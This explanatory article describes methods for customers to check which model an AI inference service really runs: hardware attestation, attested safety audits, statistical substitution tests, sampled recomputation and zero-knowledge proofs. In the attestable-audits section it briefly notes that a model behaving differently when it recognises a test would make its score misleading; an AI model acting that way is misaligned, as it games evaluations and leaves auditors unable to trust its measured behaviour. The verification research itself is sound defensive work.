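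CENSUS also tested Intel Trust Authority, a service that checks a quote on the customer's behalf and returns a signed verdict. The customer still has to compare the verdict with the original quote, or they are trusting the service instead of the hardware. This matters in practice, since CENSUS found a bug in the process and reported it to Intel. The service's combined check of the VM and the GPU did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS joined the two reports itself. It put the hash of the VM's certificate in the TDX quote, then accepted the GPU's result only over a connection that used this certificate.

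### When the weights are secret

Most of these checks require the customer to have a copy of the weights. With a closed model, the customer can't calculate the expected hash, so if a quote contains a hash of the weights, the customer doesn't know which model it belongs to.

The hash still has some value. If it stays the same, the company has not changed the model since the last request. A public log can show that all customers get the same hash, and an outside auditor with access to the weights can confirm which model it identifies. But the customer has to rely on the log or the auditor for evidence that a customer of an open-weight model can produce alone.

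Much of the work on confidential inference protects the owner of the weights rather than the customer. Confidential AI, for example, releases the decryption key only to approved software. This assures the owner that the weights went to the right program, but it does not show the customer which weights the program loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the customer's ability to verify the program as an optional requirement, but without it the customer has to trust the model's owner.

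Apple has gone furthest in publishing the software of a closed service. In *Private Cloud Compute*, its 2024 description of the servers behind Apple Intelligence, Apple promises a public log of measurements of all code that runs on them. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log, and Apple publishes the software images within 90 days. Apple protects the model files on each server against changes, but it describes the log as a record of code and does not mention the weights. Researchers can therefore check how Apple's software treats a user's data more easily than which model answered. Meta's log for Private Processing includes hashes of the model weights.

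In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that address the attacks on attestation. Apple keeps an append-only record of every Google server in the system, so a key stolen from an unlisted machine should be useless. For components that could leak user data, it also requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would still have to defeat a second source of evidence, presumably Google's Titan security chip. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

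*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that the two companies also developed open-source host software for these servers. As a result, more of the system is open to inspection than CENSUS found on Google's ordinary confidential VMs a year earlier. An independent auditor has examined Apple's controls for bringing new servers into service.

Google's own service gives outsiders less to check. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains how Gemini models run on TPU chips, behind servers that use SEV-SNP. The user's device verifies the first server. Google's systems then verify the others against internal reference values, so the user relies on Google to verify the servers that run the model. Google publishes hashes of the application programs in a ledger and had NCC Group review the design. In November 2025, Google was still planning to let outside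 experts inspect the attestation evidence.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a memory, added in September, that keeps a user's data available across devices. An answer may then depend on stored data as well as on the prompt and the weights, which makes it harder to tell from the answer whether the model has changed.

AI laboratories have published less about running services. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research in progress, and one of its main aims is to secure the model's weights. Cohere already offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the goal is to prevent both the infrastructure provider and Cohere from reading prompts and answers during processing. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* names Intel Trust Authority as the service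 that checks the attestation, so CENSUS's advice to compare Intel Trust Authority's result with the original quote applies here too.

### Attestable Audits: a test result tied to a model

A regulator or customer may care more about how a closed model behaves than about its name. Schnabl and colleagues propose running safety tests inside a confidential VM, so that the model's developer can keep the weights secret and the auditor can keep the questions secret. Otherwise, the developer could train the model to pass those questions.

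The procedure has three stages:

1. The developer can have a confidential VM quantize the model first, with an attestation that links the two versions.
2. The developer and the auditor each send their encrypted files to a confidential VM. It runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation that covers the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
3. When a user later sends a prompt, the VM checks that the model it has loaded matches the hash in the log. It then returns the answer with an attestation that includes the score.

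The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's technology for isolated VMs. The prototype had no access to a GPU, so they used the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which measured general knowledge, summary quality and toxic output.

| Set-up | Words or word parts per second | Price per 100,000 | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
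| Protected VM, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's figure for the extra cost over a GPU, 21.7 times, is for an unprotected processor. At the prices in the table, the protected audit costs about 48 times as much as one on a GPU and runs at less than a hundredth of the speed. Schnabl and colleagues expect an audit on a confidential GPU to cost as little as five times as much as one on an ordinary GPU. An audit runs only once for each version of a model, so a high price may be acceptable for a short test.

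The protocol lets a developer audit the 4-bit model and then offer the 16-bit one, on the grounds that the first closely approximates the second. This is harder to accept, because their MMLU scores differ by 7.5 percentage points and their safety scores could differ too. In the prototype, the two versions had similar rates of toxic output, at 2.4% and 2.6%, but this is one test on one model. An auditor who can use a confidential GPU should test the version that users will get.

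The attestation also does not show that the test was good. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score would be misleading even though the certificate is genuine.

### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Customers of ordinary AI services usually get only text, without a quote or the model's probabilities. They can still test whether the text looks like it came from the model they are paying for. This evidence does not depend on the chip, so a forged quote cannot affect it.

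Honest companies also serve the same model in different ways. They choose their own temperatures, add system prompts and discourage repetition, usually without telling anyone. A test that treats every unusual answer as fraud would wrongly flag many of them.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a test from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this by separating changes that affect all answers from changes that affect only some. The tester needs a copy of the named model and uses it to calculate how surprising each answer is:

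z = ( surprise of the answer − expected surprise ) / standard deviation

Suppose the model produces a common word 90% of the time and a rare one 10% at each of 100 places in an answer. Its own answers contain 10 rare words on average, with a standard deviation of 3. An answer with 20 rare words scores (20 − 10) / 3, or about 3.3.

A company that uses a higher temperature gets rare words more often in all its answers. The test therefore first looks for the temperature at which the scores average zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It reports a substitution if this count is higher than the named model would produce under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

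The researchers tested 26 honest services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated dishonest services by mixing in answers from other models. The table shows how often the test detected a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of 200 requests with a substitute model.

| Substitute | Short answers with fixed settings | Typical user requests |
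|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

One audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU. Two earlier tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in short answers once the researchers allowed for the same range of honest settings.

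The 0% detection rate is a serious weakness because Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model, is an obvious substitute. Doubling the number of requests did not help. Even when the developer's version supplied a quarter of the answers, the test detected it only 7% of the time. The same release from another company was much easier to detect, so a dishonest company might avoid detection by adjusting how it serves the substitute.

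The test also does not check for full precision. *API-TAIL* counts services with 8-bit weights as honest and allows for differences in precision when it sets its threshold. If the company in the example passed, the customer would have good evidence that it was not running a model from another family, but the result would not show that it runs the weights at 16 bits.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

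A customer with a copy of the weights can also repeat some of the company's work on a trusted machine. If the company answers a fraction f of requests dishonestly, and the customer checks m randomly chosen answers with a perfect test, the chance of catching at least one dishonest answer is

1 − ( 1 − f )ᵐ

If a company uses a different model for 10% of requests, checking 29 randomly chosen requests gives the customer a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. At 1%, the customer needs 299 checks. The customer has to check real requests, because a company that recognises test prompts can use the named model for those.

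This test requires the exact prompt and settings, and even then the answers can differ because different GPUs round their calculations slightly differently. If two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the server picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. It is more reliable to run the company's answer through the model and check how probable each word was, which is also how API-TAIL scores its answers. If the company also returns its own probabilities, the customer can compare them directly. This makes quantization easier to notice, but the customer has to distinguish it from ordinary rounding differences.

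The customer can save effort if the company also returns intermediate results. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and checking a product takes much less work than calculating it. To check whether A × B = C, the customer picks a random column of numbers r and tests whether

A × ( B × r ) = C × r

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the company returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and the returned matrix times r is (41, 94), so the customer finds the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the customer misses it.

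If the customer chooses each number in r at random from 0 and 1, a wrong product passes at most half the time. The chance that it passes 20 independent tries is below one in a million. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, each try needs over a thousand times fewer multiplications than the full product. However, the company has to send a large amount of extra data, and the check must tolerate small rounding errors, which leaves a dishonest company some room to hide a change.

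Recomputation does not protect the prompt. It also reveals a substitution only after the customer has received the answers, and perhaps acted on them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could give similar assurance for every answer, even if the weights are secret. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the company to one set of weights, much as a hash does. With each answer, it sends a proof that the answer follows from the prompt and the committed weights. The customer can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. Neither side has to trust a processor, so stolen signing keys and memory interposers are irrelevant.

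Proofs of this kind are too slow to produce for a chat service, though they might be acceptable for an occasional high-stakes decision. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, which was about a hundred times slower than an ordinary GPU.

For a closed model, a proof's commitment has the same weakness as a hash in a quote, because someone still has to confirm which model it belongs to. Proof systems usually calculate with whole numbers, so the company has to convert the weights, and the proof applies to a rounded version of the model. The proof also has to cover the random choices made during sampling, or the company could generate several answers and send the one it prefers.

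An ordinary zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the customer but not the prompt from the company. For open-weight models, cryptographers have designed protocols that split the work between two servers, so that neither learns the prompt and the customer can verify the answer. The prompt stays private only if the servers' operators do not collude.
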